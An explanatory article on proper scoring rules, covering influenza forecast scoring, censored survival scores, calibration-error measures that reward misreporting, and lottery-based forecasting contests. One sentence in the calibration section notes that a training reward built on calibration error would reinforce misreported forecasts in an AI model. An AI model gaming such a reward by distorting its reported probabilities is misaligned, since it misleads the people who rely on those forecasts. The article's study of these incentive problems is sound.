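The altered forecasts scored better on all seven quantities, without any new information about influenza. For forecasts one week ahead, the gain is equivalent to raising the typical probability within the counted range from 74% to 83%. The altered forecasts of the percentages consisted of spikes with gaps between them, which Bracher thought unlikely to be useful to public health experts. The test covers one team in one season, so it doesn't show how much the contest rankings could have changed.

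Bracher strongly doubts that any team gamed the score on purpose. But modellers often try many settings on past data and keep whichever scores best, which could produce overconfident forecasts without anyone intending it. At least one team had a safeguard against this. *Nonmechanistic forecasts of seasonal influenza with iterative one-week-ahead distributions* (2018) describes the single-bin log score as proper, and the team used it to decide how to combine their models, even though FluSight used the multibin score.

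That paper appeared before Bracher's criticism, so forecasters already knew the difference. Bracher adds that Nicholas Reich and colleagues, who answered the criticism for the FluSight side, also say the multibin score is improper. Bracher's example therefore did not refute a theorem. The organisers had chosen an improper score because they thought it measured the kind of accuracy health officials need.

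Bracher first made the criticism in a 2019 letter to a journal, recommending a proper score for the evaluation and easier measures as a supplement. Reich and colleagues replied by discussing how useful different scoring rules are in public health. From the 2019–20 season, FluSight counted only the observed bin. *Accurate influenza forecasts using type-specific incidence data for small geographic units* (Turtle, Riley and colleagues, 2021) attributes this change to Bracher's work and the reply.

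The new score was still not quite proper. Its formula, given in *Fast and accurate influenza forecasting in the United States with Inferno*, replaces any score below −10 with −10. As *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format* points out, this floor makes the log score improper, like the floor in *AlphaBet*, because forecasters can raise their expected score by moving probabilities below about 0.000045 to likelier bins. With FluSight's 131 bins for the percentages, the expected gain is at most about 0.006, far less than the 0.11 that the Los Alamos one-week-ahead forecasts gained under the multibin score.

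FluSight has since switched to forecasting hospital admissions. *Evaluation of FluSight influenza forecasting in the 2021–22 and 2022–23 seasons* (2024) uses the weighted interval score. This score is proper for the quantiles that teams report because it combines quantile penalties like the one in the shopkeeper example.

### Log scores that give some outcomes more weight

A bank may care much more about accurate forecasts of large losses than about forecasts for ordinary days. In 2007, the economists Gianni Amisano and Raffaella Giacomini proposed comparing forecasts by multiplying the log score by a weight that depends on the outcome. In separate 2011 papers, Cees Diks and colleagues and Tilmann Gneiting and Roopesh Ranjan pointed out that the weighted score is improper and offered replacements.

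Suppose a forecaster believes that tomorrow will bring a large loss with probability 0.1, a small loss with probability 0.2 and no loss with probability 0.7. The bank gives a weight of 1 to both kinds of loss and 0 to days without one. The expected score for an honest report is

0.1 × ln 0.1 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.552.

If the forecaster instead reports probabilities of 1/3, 2/3 and 0, the expected score is

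0.1 × ln(1/3) + 0.2 × ln(2/3) = −0.191.

On a day without a loss, every forecaster scores zero, so there is no penalty for having said that a loss was certain. For any set of weights, a forecaster does best by multiplying the probability they believe for each outcome by that outcome's weight, then rescaling the results to add up to 1. Honesty is therefore optimal only if all the outcomes the forecaster considers possible have the same weight.

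Diks and colleagues offered two repairs. The first scores a forecast only on days with a loss, and only on how it divides the probability of a loss between large and small losses. This is proper but not strictly proper, because a forecaster who reports 0.01 and 0.02 for the two kinds of loss scores the same as one who reports 0.1 and 0.2. The second, the censored likelihood score, also scores days without a loss, by giving the forecaster the logarithm of the total probability assigned to all outcomes without a loss. In the example, an honest forecaster then expects a score of −0.802, while the forecaster who ruled out a day without a loss expects minus infinity.

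scoringrules' *Weighted scoring rules*, part of the documentation for a software package, describes a more general repair by Hajo Holzmann and Bernhard Klar. They add a proper score for whether the outcome fell in the region of interest. If that score is the log score, the result can be the censored likelihood score. The package omits the other combinations because the two scores being added may have incompatible scales.

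Gneiting and Ranjan's replacement builds on the continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS, which evaluates a forecast of a whole distribution. The CRPS adds up the Brier penalties for every possible threshold, where each penalty scores the forecast probability that the outcome falls at or below that threshold. A bank can give more weight to thresholds in the range of large losses. Each Brier penalty is proper, so the weighted total is proper too, as long as the weights do not depend on the outcome.

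### Patients who leave a study early

Doctors want to forecast how long a patient will live, or how long a cancer will stay away. Researchers test these forecasts on data where many outcomes are missing, because patients drop out or the study ends before the event happens. Statisticians call this censoring. For a censored patient, researchers know only that the event had not happened when follow-up ended.

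Anand Avati and colleagues (2020) proposed a version of the CRPS for these data, the survival-CRPS, for which lower is better. If a patient has the event, the score adds up the Brier penalties over all times, as the CRPS does. If a patient leaves before the event, it adds them up only to the time of leaving. They claimed that the score is proper because it is a weighted CRPS, with a weight of 1 wherever the outcome is uncensored and 0 elsewhere.

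Rindt, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *Survival Regression with Proper Scoring Rules and Monotonic Neural Networks*, show that this argument fails because the weights depend on the outcome. Suppose a patient's follow-up will end after two years. If the patient has the event before then, the survival-CRPS counts penalties for all later times, including those after two years. Otherwise, it counts penalties only up to two years. A genuine weighted CRPS would stop at two years in both cases. The extra penalties apply only to patients who had the event, so a forecaster can avoid them by claiming that everyone will have the event within two years.

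A small example shows how the bias arises when only some patients leave. Suppose 100 patients recover from a cancer and 20 relapse in the first year. After one year, 40 of the remaining 80 leave the study for reasons unrelated to their health. Of the 40 who stay, 10 relapse in the second year and 30 do not. If the patients who left relapse at the same rate, the study misses another 10 relapses, so the true risk of relapse within two years is 40%.

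At the two-year mark, the survival-CRPS includes only the 30 patients known to have relapsed and the 30 still under observation without a relapse. It excludes the 40 who left, although 30 of them are also free of relapse. The forecast with the lowest average penalty is therefore 50%. When leaving is unrelated to the event, the forecast this score favors is always too high, because patients who relapse early remain in the calculation while patients who might have relapsed later can drop out.

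Rindt and colleagues confirmed the flaw with a simulation. The true event times averaged nearly 90 and never exceeded 200. Patients left the study after an average of 10, so about nine in ten left before having the event. A false forecast with an average of 25 scored 1.646, compared with 3.884 for the true distribution, where lower is better. Exact integration gives about 1.68 and 3.88, so chance does not explain the gap.

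The 2026 version of *When Are Scoring Rules Proper?* (Zobolas, Sonabend and colleagues) gives a counterexample that needs no simulation. The times to the event and to departure are both exponentially distributed with mean 1, so half the patients leave before the event. A forecast with a mean of two thirds gets a better expected score (0.1952) than the true distribution (0.2083).

Both papers recommend a censored version of the log score. For a patient who has the event, the score is the logarithm of the probability density that the forecast gave to the time of the event. For a patient who leaves first, it is the logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to having no event by then. If a patient is due to leave at time c, researchers will observe either the time of an event before c or no event by c. The censored score is the ordinary log score applied to that observation, so honesty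 is optimal whatever c is.

Rindt and colleagues adapted this proof from Diks and colleagues' work on weighted scores. It assumes that, among patients with the same recorded characteristics, when a patient leaves the study is independent of when the event happens. The proof can't show that honesty is strictly better for times that no patient's follow-up reaches, because a forecaster can say anything about those times without affecting the score.

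Events must be distinguished from departures. In Zobolas and colleagues' example with equal means, a researcher who applied the uncensored log score and treated every departure as an event would favour a forecast with twice the true event rate. That forecast has an expected penalty of 0.31, compared with 0.50 for the truth.

### Concordance

Researchers have traditionally judged survival models by concordance, which measures how well a model ranks patients by risk. The time-dependent version uses pairs of patients in which the second is still under observation when the first has the event. The score rises with each pair in which the model gave the first patient the lower probability of remaining event-free up to that time.

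Only the order of the probabilities affects the score, so a model can get every probability badly wrong and still score well. Rindt and colleagues prove that a false distribution can even score better than the true one. In their example, one group of patients has events only between times 0 and 1, 2 and 3, and so on, while the other has events only between times 1 and 2, 3 and 4, and so on. The first group never has the higher true probability of remaining event-free, so a model that reports the true probabilities ranks patients in that group as the riskier ones throughout. That ranking is wrong whenever a patient in the second group has an event while one in the first is still event-free.

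Rindt and colleagues constructed a false distribution that always gives the lower probability to whichever group is currently having events. Its concordance was 0.749, compared with 0.541 for the true distribution. The true distribution had the better censored log score, −1.375 compared with −11.029 for the false one.

The same conflict appeared on real data. DeepHit, a neural network trained partly to rank patients well, had the highest concordance on four of the five datasets that Rindt and colleagues used and the lowest censored log score on four of the five. The exact log scores are uncertain because DeepHit produces probabilities only for separate points in time, so they had to approximate them. Among many versions of their own model, rankings by concordance had an average correlation of only 0.17 with rankings by the censored log score.

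Concordance can still measure how well a model ranks patients by risk, but it is a mistake to use it to decide which model gives the most accurate probabilities.

### The censored Brier score

Erika Graf and colleagues introduced another solution in 1999, which corrects for the missing patients by giving more weight to those who remain. The score takes the Brier penalty for each patient whose status at a chosen time is known, and divides it by the probability that a patient would still have been in the study. This is the probability of staying until the event for patients who have had it by then, and until the chosen time for the others.

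In the example with 100 patients, nobody left before the first 20 relapses, so each of these counts once. Only half of the remaining 80 patients stayed for the second year, so the 10 later relapses and the 30 patients without a relapse each count twice. The weighted totals are therefore 40 relapses and 60 patients without one, and the forecast with the best score is the true risk of 40%.

Rindt and colleagues show that the censored Brier score is proper when the time at which a patient leaves the study is unrelated to both the time of the event and the characteristics the model uses, and when researchers know the true probabilities of staying in the study. In practice, researchers usually estimate these probabilities from all the patients together.

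This fails if some kinds of patient leave the study sooner than others. In Rindt and colleagues' counterexample, 90% of patients leave after an average of one unit of time and the other 10% never leave, while the event takes an average of 10 units in both groups. At time 4, about 12% of all patients would still be in the study, but only 2% of the larger group would be. The score should therefore multiply the penalties on the event-free patients left in that group by about 55, but it multiplies them by less than 9.

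Events in the larger group also get too little weight, but the problem is less severe because many of them happen earlier, when more of the group is still present. As a result, the forecast that scores best for this group gives about a one-third chance of remaining event-free at time 4, when the true chance is two thirds. In the simulation, a forecast that predicted the group's events too early scored 0.204 and the true forecast scored 0.220, where lower is better.

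A researcher can avoid this by estimating the probability of staying separately for each kind of patient. But evaluating the survival model then requires a second model, of who leaves and when, and the researcher has to decide which version of that model to trust. Zobolas and colleagues list many comparisons of survival models in which departure is allowed to depend on patients' characteristics, but the probability of staying is still estimated once for everyone. The theorem that shows the score is proper does not apply to those comparisons.

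### Does the score fail when some people never have the event?

A direct calculation shows that Zobolas and colleagues are mistaken about a deeper flaw they also claim to have found in the censored Brier score. They argue that the score favours forecasts that are too pessimistic when some patients are cured and will never relapse, and some would never leave the study. They claim this happens even when leaving is unrelated to relapse and researchers know every probability exactly.

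Let S_Y(t) be the probability that a patient has had no event by time t, and S_C(t) the probability that they have not left by then. Let T be the time at which the patient either has the event or leaves, whichever comes first. If the forecast probability of being event-free at t is x, the expected penalty is

x² × (1 − S_Y(t)) + (1 − x)² × P(T > t) / S_C(t).

A patient has T greater than t exactly when both the event and the departure come after t or never happen at all. Since the two are independent, P(T > t) = S_Y(t) × S_C(t). The division by S_C(t) cancels the second factor, leaving

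x² × (1 − S_Y(t)) + (1 − x)² × S_Y(t).

This is the ordinary expected Brier penalty, which is lowest when x = S_Y(t). The argument holds even if some patients never have the event.

Zobolas and colleagues calculate the second term in appendix B.5 by adding up the events and departures at finite times after t. That gives S_Y(t) × S_C(t) − ε, where ε is the probability that a patient neither has the event nor leaves, however long the study lasts. Those patients are still under observation and event-free at time t, so the score includes a penalty for them. The appendix omits this penalty, which accounts for all of the claimed bias.

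Suppose that, of the 30 patients still in the study without a relapse after two years, 12 would never relapse or leave. The table shows how each calculation counts the patients.

| Calculation | Relapsed | Free of relapse | Best forecast of relapse |
|---|---|---|---|
| All outcomes known | 40 | 60 | 40% |
| Survival-CRPS | 30 | 30 | 50% |
| Censored Brier score | 20 + 2 × 10 = 40 | 2 × 30 = 60 | 40% |
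| Censored Brier score as calculated in appendix B.5 | 20 + 2 × 10 = 40 | 2 × 18 = 36 | 53% |

The paper's case against the censored log score has the same gap. In the example in appendix B.4, 20% of patients never have the event, and a false forecast puts this share at 10%. Zobolas and colleagues calculate that the false forecast has an expected penalty 0.0117 lower than the true one. But their calculation omits the 4% of patients who neither have the event nor leave, for whom the false forecast's penalty is higher by ln(0.2/0.1), or 0.693. Including these patients raises the false forecast's expected penalty by 0.028 relative to the true forecast's, which makes it about 0.016 higher overall.

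According to the paper, language models helped verify the derivations. The algebra in these two appendices is correct, but the expectation omits some of the patients the scores evaluate. The formal statement therefore differs from the intended claim, which is the kind of error Garg found most often in machine-checked proofs.

Zobolas and colleagues suggest that the flaw matters in practice because every real study ends, but the end of a study also counts as a departure. If everyone's follow-up stops after five years, nobody stays for ever, and ε is zero. The score would be biased if researchers deleted the patients who were still event-free at the end, but they usually record these patients as censored on the final day.

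The paper's simulations do not support the claim either. Most of them use distributions in which everyone eventually has the event, so ε is again zero. With only 10 patients per sample, false forecasts did significantly better on average than the truth in 44.6% of simulations at the earliest of three evaluation times, but in only 7.4% at the middle one. The problem disappeared with 10,000 patients. The paper's formula predicts almost no bias at early times, so the early result must have another cause. It may be that the evaluation times were percentiles of the observed times, and so depended on the data being scored.

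In another simulation, every study ended at the point by which 80% of people would have had the event. Even with 10,000 patients, false forecasts scored better than the true one in 6.35% of runs at the latest evaluation time, which was the 90th percentile of the observed times. If more than a tenth of patients last until the end of a study, this percentile is the final day. No patient's time is later, so nobody counts as event-free, and the forecast that everyone has had the event scores best. This would explain the result without any flaw in the score at earlier times.

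Zobolas and colleagues advise stopping the evaluation before the end of follow-up, for example at the 80th percentile of observed times, and that advice is still sound. Few patients remain near the end, so the score multiplies their penalties by large and uncertain weights, and on the final day it may count no survivors.

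## Can a forecaster improve a calibration measure by misreporting?

A forecaster is calibrated if events given a probability of 70% happen 70% of the time. The usual measure of departures from this is the expected calibration error, or ECE. An analyst groups together all forecasts with the same stated probability, finds the gap between that probability and the share of those events that happened, and averages the gaps, giving larger groups more weight. If a forecaster made T forecasts and reported p on n(p) occasions, and a share f(p) of those events happened, then

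ECE = the sum over all reported values p of (n(p) / T) × |f(p) − p|.

A forecaster who reports the true probability of every event is calibrated in the long run, but misreporting can still give a lower expected ECE, even with only two events.

### A score for the whole record

The Brier score of a long record is an average of separate penalties, one for each forecast, so a proof that honest reporting is optimal for one event also applies to a thousand. The ECE can't be split this way, because the gap for a report of 0.7 depends on all the other events for which the forecaster reported 0.7. Researchers therefore define truthfulness for whole sequences. A calibration measure is truthful if, whatever the true probabilities are, reporting them all honestly gives the lowest expected error.

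Suppose two independent events have probabilities of 0.4 and 0.6. The honest forecaster reports those numbers, and another forecaster reports 0.5 for both.

| Outcome | Probability | ECE of the honest reports | ECE of 0.5 for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither happens | 0.24 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Only the first happens | 0.16 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Only the second happens | 0.36 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Both happen | 0.24 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
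| Expected error | | 0.48 | 0.24 |

The misreport halves the expected error and never produces a larger error than honest reporting. Under the Brier score, however, honest reporting has the lower expected penalty, 0.24 per event compared with 0.25 for the misreport.

The honest forecaster loses because each report appears only once, so the observed frequency in each group is 0 or 1. Putting both events in one group lets good and bad luck cancel out. With 100 events of each kind, the expected error falls to about 0.039 for the honest forecaster, but to about 0.028 for the other. If every forecast is different, more data doesn't help the honest forecaster. Hartline, Hu and Wu (2025), in *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure*, consider true probabilities spread evenly between 1/3 and 2/3. The honest forecaster's ECE is at least 1/3 however many events there are, while the ECE of a forecaster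 who always says 0.5 approaches zero as the number of events grows. They also prove that replacing every forecast with the average forecast never raises the ECE, whatever the outcomes.

Analysts usually reduce this problem by grouping similar forecasts into bins, such as 0.6 to 0.7. But a forecaster who always gives the same number still has an advantage, because all of their forecasts fall in one large bin. In *Truthful Calibration Errors for Multi-Class Prediction*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2025) calculate that with n forecasts in m bins, chance alone gives the honest forecaster an error of order √(m/n), compared with 1/√n for the constant forecaster. With ten bins, the honest forecaster's error is up to about three times as large.

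### Correcting past luck

A forecaster who sees each outcome before making the next forecast can do even better. *Truthfulness of Calibration Measures* (Haghtalab, Qiao and colleagues, 2024) describes a sequence of three-event blocks. The first event in each block is a fair coin flip, the second never happens and the third always does, so the honest forecaster reports 1/2, 0 and 1.

A strategic forecaster also reports 1/2 for the coin flip, but then misreports a later event to offset the result. After heads, they report 1/2 for the event that never happens, and after tails they report 1/2 for the event that always happens. Exactly half of the events they gave a probability of 1/2 then happen, so their ECE is zero. Over 100 blocks, the honest forecaster's count of heads differs from 50 by about 4 on average, so their ECE is positive.

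The researchers define approximate truthfulness by comparing the honest forecaster's expected penalty with the lowest that any strategy could achieve. A measure is (α, β)-truthful if, for every process that generates the outcomes,

honest penalty ≤ α × lowest possible penalty + β.

A measure is exactly truthful when α = 1 and β = 0. Penalties are summed over T forecasts, so if the penalty grows in proportion to T, the average error per forecast never shrinks to zero. All seven existing calibration measures examined were far from truthful.

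| Measure | What it measures | Strategic penalty | Honest penalty grows at least like |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECE | Gaps between reports and frequencies | 0 | T |
| Maximum swap regret | The most a user could have gained by changing their response to each forecast value | 0 | T |
| Smooth calibration error | Gaps, with similar weights for similar reports | 0 | √T |
| Distance from calibration | The smallest change to the reports that would make them calibrated | 0 | √T |
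| Interval calibration error | Gaps within bins, plus a charge for wide bins | 0 | √T |
| Laplace-kernel calibration error | A variant of the smooth calibration error | 0 | √T |
| U-calibration error | The most any user could have lost compared with following the best constant forecast | Bounded | √T |

The results for ECE and swap regret use coins with slightly different biases, so that the honest forecaster never repeats a report. The problem is more general. For any independent events whose probabilities stay away from 0 and 1, Haghtalab and colleagues prove that honest reporting gives a smooth calibration error of order √T, while some other strategy keeps the error to a power of log T.

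Proper scores are truthful, but they don't measure calibration. A forecaster who gives 1/2 to each of 1,000 fair coin flips is perfectly calibrated and still has a total Brier penalty of 250. The researchers therefore also require a measure to be complete, meaning the average penalty for correct forecasts approaches zero, and sound, meaning the average penalty for consistently wrong forecasts does not approach zero.

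Their own measure, the subsampled smooth calibration error, meets both requirements and is approximately truthful. It builds on the smooth calibration error, which weights the difference between each outcome and its forecast. The weights lie between −1 and 1 and change only gradually with the stated probability, and the error is the largest weighted sum that any such weights can produce. The subsampled version keeps each forecast with probability one half, calculates the error for the forecasts that remain, and averages over all possible selections.

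The strategic forecaster can cancel a coin flip only if both the flip and the later false report count, but a random selection often includes only one of them. In the example with 100 blocks, the smooth calibration error is about 4.0 for the honest forecaster and 0 for the strategic one. With subsampling, both have the same expected penalty, about 2.8. In general, the penalty for honest reporting is at most a constant multiple of the lowest possible penalty, but the theorem does not specify the constant.

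The guarantee also assumes that forecasts don't affect later outcomes. Suppose every event is a fair coin flip, but a first forecast of 0 would stop all later events from happening. An honest forecaster reports 1/2 throughout and has a penalty of order √T, while the penalty for always reporting 0 stays bounded. Haghtalab and colleagues call this case highly contrived and note that almost any calibration measure would fail in it.

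### Taking the worst of many proper scores

The failure of U-calibration is surprising because the measure is built from proper scores. Different people use the same forecast for different decisions, and each decision problem corresponds to a proper score. U-calibration is the largest difference, across these scores, between the forecaster's total penalty and that of the best constant forecast in hindsight. A low value guarantees that nobody who relied on the forecasts would have done much better by relying on a constant one.

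Honesty minimizes the expected penalty under each score separately, but U-calibration uses whichever score turns out worst once the outcomes are known. Suppose an event has a probability of 0.5, and two traders use the forecast to decide whether to buy or sell a ticket that pays $1 if the event happens. One can trade at 40 cents and the other at 60 cents.

| Report | If the event happens | If it does not | Worse result, on average |
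|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | First trader gains 60¢, second loses 40¢ | First loses 40¢, second gains 60¢ | Loss of 40¢ |
| 0.7 | First gains 60¢, second gains 40¢ | First loses 40¢, second loses 60¢ | Loss of 10¢ |

With the honest report, the first trader buys and the second sells, and each expects to gain 10 cents. But because they take opposite sides, one of them always loses 40 cents. With a report of 0.7, both buy. The second trader now expects to lose 10 cents, but the average loss of the trader who does worse falls from 40 cents to 10. The misreport also scores better if we measure how far each trader falls short of the better trade in hindsight, as in U-calibration. The larger of the two shortfalls then averages 60 cents with the misreport and 80 with the honest report.

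*Truthfulness of Decision-Theoretic Calibration Measures* (Qiao and Zhao, 2025) shows that subsampling does not solve this problem. In one of its examples, half of the T events have probability 0.2 and the other half 0.8. Honest reports have a U-calibration error of order √T. Reporting 0.4 and 0.6 instead exaggerates the uncertainty, but gives an expected error that shrinks exponentially as T grows.

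A trader who can buy or sell tickets at 21 cents shows why. With honest forecasts, the trader sells tickets on the less likely events, and would have done better buying them if 22% of those events happen by chance. With the exaggerated forecasts, the trader always buys, as they would with a constant forecast of 0.5, so they have no regret relative to that forecast. But the exaggerated forecasts also lead someone trading at 30 cents to buy tickets that pay out only 20% of the time. They lose an average of 10 cents a ticket, when selling would have earned them 10 cents. U-calibration doesn't count this loss because the constant forecast would have caused it too.

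Qiao and Zhao propose a different measure, subsampled step calibration. For each possible cutoff, it sums the outcomes minus the forecasts over reports at or below the cutoff, then takes the largest absolute total. It averages this value over random selections of forecasts, as in the earlier measure. In the example with probabilities of 0.2 and 0.8, the expected penalty for 1,000 events is about 8 for honest reports and about 50 for the exaggerated ones.

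Step calibration limits the regret of every user, up to a constant factor. For independent events with fixed probabilities, it is also truthful up to a constant factor. When probabilities depend on earlier outcomes, the truthfulness guarantee requires some randomness in each probability and weakens as that randomness shrinks.

Without that randomness, Qiao and Zhao prove that no measure can at once protect all users, give small penalties to correct forecasts of fair coins, and be even roughly truthful. In their proof, each probability is extremely close to 1/2, but it moves slightly up after an event happens and slightly down after one does not. As a result, all the events that happened have forecasts below some cutoff, and all the others have forecasts above it. A user whose decision changed at that cutoff would have been wrong every time, so the honest forecaster's penalty grows in proportion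 to T. A forecaster who always said 1/2 would have a penalty of order √T.

### A truthful measure for independent events

A calibration measure can be exactly truthful when the forecaster submits all forecasts before seeing any outcomes and the events are independent. Hartline, Hu and Wu's averaged two-bin calibration error (ATB) is one such measure. It divides the forecasts into those below a cutoff and those at or above it. In each bin, it sums the forecasts minus the outcomes and squares the total. ATB is the sum of the two squares divided by T², averaged over all cutoffs between 0 and 1.

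The proof uses the fact that the variance of a sum of independent outcomes is the sum of their variances. If the true probabilities are p₁, …, p_T, the expected ATB is

(the ATB with outcomes replaced by true probabilities) + (1/T²) × the sum of all pₜ(1 − pₜ).

The first term is never negative, and it is zero for honest reports. The second term is the effect of chance, which is the same however the reports divide the events into bins. In the usual ECE, the effect of chance depends on how the events are divided, because the measure divides by the size of each bin, which makes larger bins less noisy.

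In the example with probabilities of 0.4 and 0.6, the expected ATB is 0.12 whether the forecaster reports honestly or reports 0.5 twice, because the two errors cancel. ATB is therefore truthful but not strictly truthful for a fixed list of events. Hartline and colleagues prove that honesty is the only optimal strategy if the events are a random sample and the forecaster commits to a rule before seeing which ones are drawn.

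Even then, the advantage of honest reporting is small. If half of the events have a probability of 0.4 and half have a probability of 0.6, the expected ATB for T events is 0.24/T for honest reports and 0.25/T for always saying 0.5. With 1,000 events, the difference is 0.00001, compared with 0.01 under the Brier score. Any complete measure has this limitation, because both forecasters are calibrated and their penalties must therefore approach zero as T grows.

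The theorem would also fail without its independence assumption. Suppose two neighbouring towns either both get rain or both stay dry, with equal probability. Honestly reporting 0.5 for each town gives an expected ATB of 0.25, while reporting 0.25 for one and 0.75 for the other gives about 0.20. The theorem is correct, but an organiser who scored such forecasts with ATB would reward misreporting.

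Lu and colleagues extend the approach to questions with more than two possible answers, where analysts often check only the probability given to the likeliest answer. Applying a truthful yes-or-no measure to that probability is not enough, because the forecaster also chooses which answer to name. Suppose one of ten answers has a probability of 0.5 and the other nine share the rest equally. Naming the likeliest answer with 50% confidence gives an expected squared error of 0.25, but the forecaster can lower this to about 0.05 by naming one of the others with just over 10% confidence. Lu and colleagues fix this by adding a small penalty for wrong answers.

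### The limit for sequential forecasts

Hartline and colleagues left open whether an exactly truthful calibration measure exists for forecasters who see outcomes as they go. Gokul, Hu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Truthful Calibration Measures for Sequential Prediction* that no such measure can be both complete and sound, even if the events are independent.

A forecaster predicts whether each of ten fair coins will land heads, then predicts ten events that are certain to happen. There is a 1 in 1,024 chance that all ten coins land tails. In that case, an honest forecaster has reported 1/2 for ten events that didn't happen, and then reports 1 for ten that do. If the forecaster keeps reporting 1/2 instead, exactly half of the events given that probability happen, and the record looks perfectly calibrated. Under any measure that ignores the order of the forecasts and gives this record a better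 score than the honest one, a forecaster who misreports only in this rare case does better on average than one who is always honest.

The general proof covers measures that do depend on order. It starts with a random record that is calibrated and changes it, one forecast at a time, into one that is not. A complete and sound measure gives the final record a higher expected penalty once T is large enough, so at least one change must raise it. The last step is to construct a sequence of events in which an honest forecaster has to make that change but a strategic one can avoid it.

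The gain this proof guarantees shrinks exponentially as T grows. The researchers also show that a measure can be very close to truthful. They subtract an allowance for chance from the smooth calibration error, count any negative result as zero, and add a small multiple of the Brier score. An honest forecaster's smooth calibration error almost always stays within the allowance, and no strategy has a lower expected Brier score than honesty. The ratio of the honest penalty to the lowest possible one therefore approaches 1 almost exponentially fast.

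The allowance can be large in practice. In one version the theorem permits, it is 0.1 for 10,000 forecasts, so only the small Brier term would normally penalize a forecaster whose reports are all 0.05 too high.

### Is calibration error only a diagnostic?

Even if the ECE is not used as a reward, it can help to check calibration, provided that the forecasters gain nothing from a low ECE and the analyst allows for chance. For example, it can help a doctor check whether patients given a 40% risk of cancer actually have cancer 40% of the time. In the two-event example, an ECE of 0.5 is no evidence of miscalibration, because honest reports have an expected ECE of 0.48. For a larger record, an analyst can find the right comparison by assuming that the reports are correct, simulating outcomes from them many times, and calculating the ECE each time.

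The reply fails once the result affects the forecasters. If a hospital ranked its doctors by ECE, a doctor could rise in the ranking by reporting the average risk for every patient, which would be useless for deciding whom to treat. Even without a prize, a published ranking can encourage such misreporting if forecasters care about their position. The reply also fails when an AI developer includes calibration error in a training reward, since training then reinforces whatever reports lower that error.

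A calibration measure can favour distorted forecasts even when nobody intends to manipulate it. Lu and colleagues note that researchers use calibration errors to compare and tune models, and choosing the version with the lowest error can favour vaguer forecasts, much as tuning on FluSight's multibin score could favour overconfident ones. They compared versions of a small image-recognition network trained on different subsets of the same data. Under a standard binned error, the relationship between calibration and predictive quality reversed when they changed the number of bins from 5 to 2,000, whereas it stayed the same under their truthful measures. The standard error's rankings can therefore be unreliable even when it is used only as a diagnostic.

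A proper score is usually better than the ECE for ranking forecasters, because it rewards informative forecasts as well as calibrated ones. An organiser can still publish the ECE to show where forecasts go wrong, as long as it doesn't affect the ranking.

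## Does a proper score stay honest inside a contest or a market?

A proper score is better than calibration error for ranking forecasters, but ranking them can give them a reason to lie. Suppose two forecasters both believe that an event has probability 0.7, and the one with the better Brier score wins a prize. If both report 0.7, they tie, and each has an even chance of the prize. If one reports 0.71 instead, that forecaster scores better whenever the event happens, and so wins with probability 0.7. The misreport adds only 0.0001 to the forecaster's expected Brier penalty.

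The other forecaster can respond with 0.72, and the race ends only when both report 1. The organiser then learns only which outcome they consider more likely.

### One prize for the best score

The best forecaster in a contest can have no chance of winning if she reports honestly. *Efficient Competitions and Online Learning with Strategic Forecasters* (Frongillo, Gomez and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which an event has a true probability of 0.5. Alice reports 0.5, Bob 0.9 and Charlie 0.1. Bob wins if the event happens, and Charlie wins if it does not. Alice can win only by reporting a probability above 0.9 or below 0.1, which gives her an even chance.

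Andrew Landgraf thought this way when he won a 2017 contest on the data-science site Kaggle to predict the results of a college basketball tournament. According to his account, quoted in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021), he modeled both the games and the other contestants' likely entries, then searched for the entry most likely to finish in the top five.

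Witkowski and colleagues prove that no contest that picks a single winner without using chance can be strictly truthful. With one event and the rivals' reports held fixed, a report can have only four effects: it wins whatever happens, loses whatever happens, wins only if the event happens, or wins only if it doesn't. A forecaster can choose among infinitely many probabilities, so many of them must have the same effect, and the honest one can't always be strictly better than the rest. Adding events increases the number of possible effects, but that number stays finite.

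The theorem does not imply that every such contest rewards lying. A contest that always gave the prize to the oldest entrant would not reward lying, but like a flat payment, it would give entrants no incentive to report honestly. The usual contest, in which the best total score wins, does reward lying.

### Replacing the ranking with a lottery

Witkowski and colleagues' alternative is the Event Lotteries Forecasting Competition Mechanism, or ELF. For a single event, the organiser gives each forecaster a proper score between 0 and 1, such as one minus the Brier penalty. With n forecasters, each one's chance of winning is

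1/n + (1/n) × (own score − average score of the others).

The organiser then draws the winner at random with these chances. They add up to 1 because the differences from the average cancel out, and none is negative because every score lies between 0 and 1. A forecaster's report affects only their own score in this formula, so they maximize their chance of winning by maximizing their expected score.

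In the opening example, reporting 0.71 now lowers the chance of winning from 50% to 49.995%, and reporting 1 lowers it to 45.5%. Risk aversion makes no difference, since there is only one prize and a higher chance of winning it is always better.

The subtraction matters because dividing each score by the sum of all the scores, which also gives chances that add up to 1, can make a dishonest report optimal. That sum depends on the outcome, so an extra point raises a forecaster's chance more in some outcomes than in others. If two forecasters both believe 0.7 and one reports it honestly, the other does best under this rule by reporting about 0.625.

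ELF gives better forecasters only a slightly better chance of winning. If the true probability is 0.7, a forecaster who reports it beats a rival who reports 0.5 52% of the time. In an ordinary contest with the same two reports, the better forecaster would win 70% of the time. Witkowski and colleagues consider strictly truthful contests with one event and two forecasters, where the rules treat both forecasters alike and their chances of winning vary smoothly with their reports. They prove that no such contest can improve on ELF without sometimes favouring the less accurate forecaster.

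With several events, the organiser can average each forecaster's chances across them, which is equivalent to picking one event at random and holding the lottery for that event. This version of ELF remains strictly truthful even if the events are related. But no forecaster's chance can exceed 2/n, so a perfect forecaster among 100 entrants wins at most 2% of the time, regardless of the number of events.

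A variant called I-ELF holds a separate lottery for each event and gives the prize to the forecaster who wins the most lotteries. As the number of independent events grows, the probability that the most accurate forecaster wins approaches 1. But I-ELF is truthful only if forecasters believe that the outcome of one event, and their rivals' reports on it, give no information about the other events. For example, a forecaster might expect the forecasting contest to be close if a certain candidate wins an election, and expect one forecaster to win easily if the candidate loses. The election lottery is then more likely to decide the prize if the candidate wins, so the forecaster gains by overstating the candidate's probability of winning, just as outcome-dependent weights distort the log score.

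I-ELF also needs many events to identify a good forecaster. Suppose one perfect forecaster competes against 99 who are always completely wrong. In each lottery, the perfect forecaster has a 2% chance of winning and each of the others has just under 1%. After 500 events, the perfect forecaster has won 10 lotteries on average, but there is about a 70% chance that at least one of the others has won more than 10.

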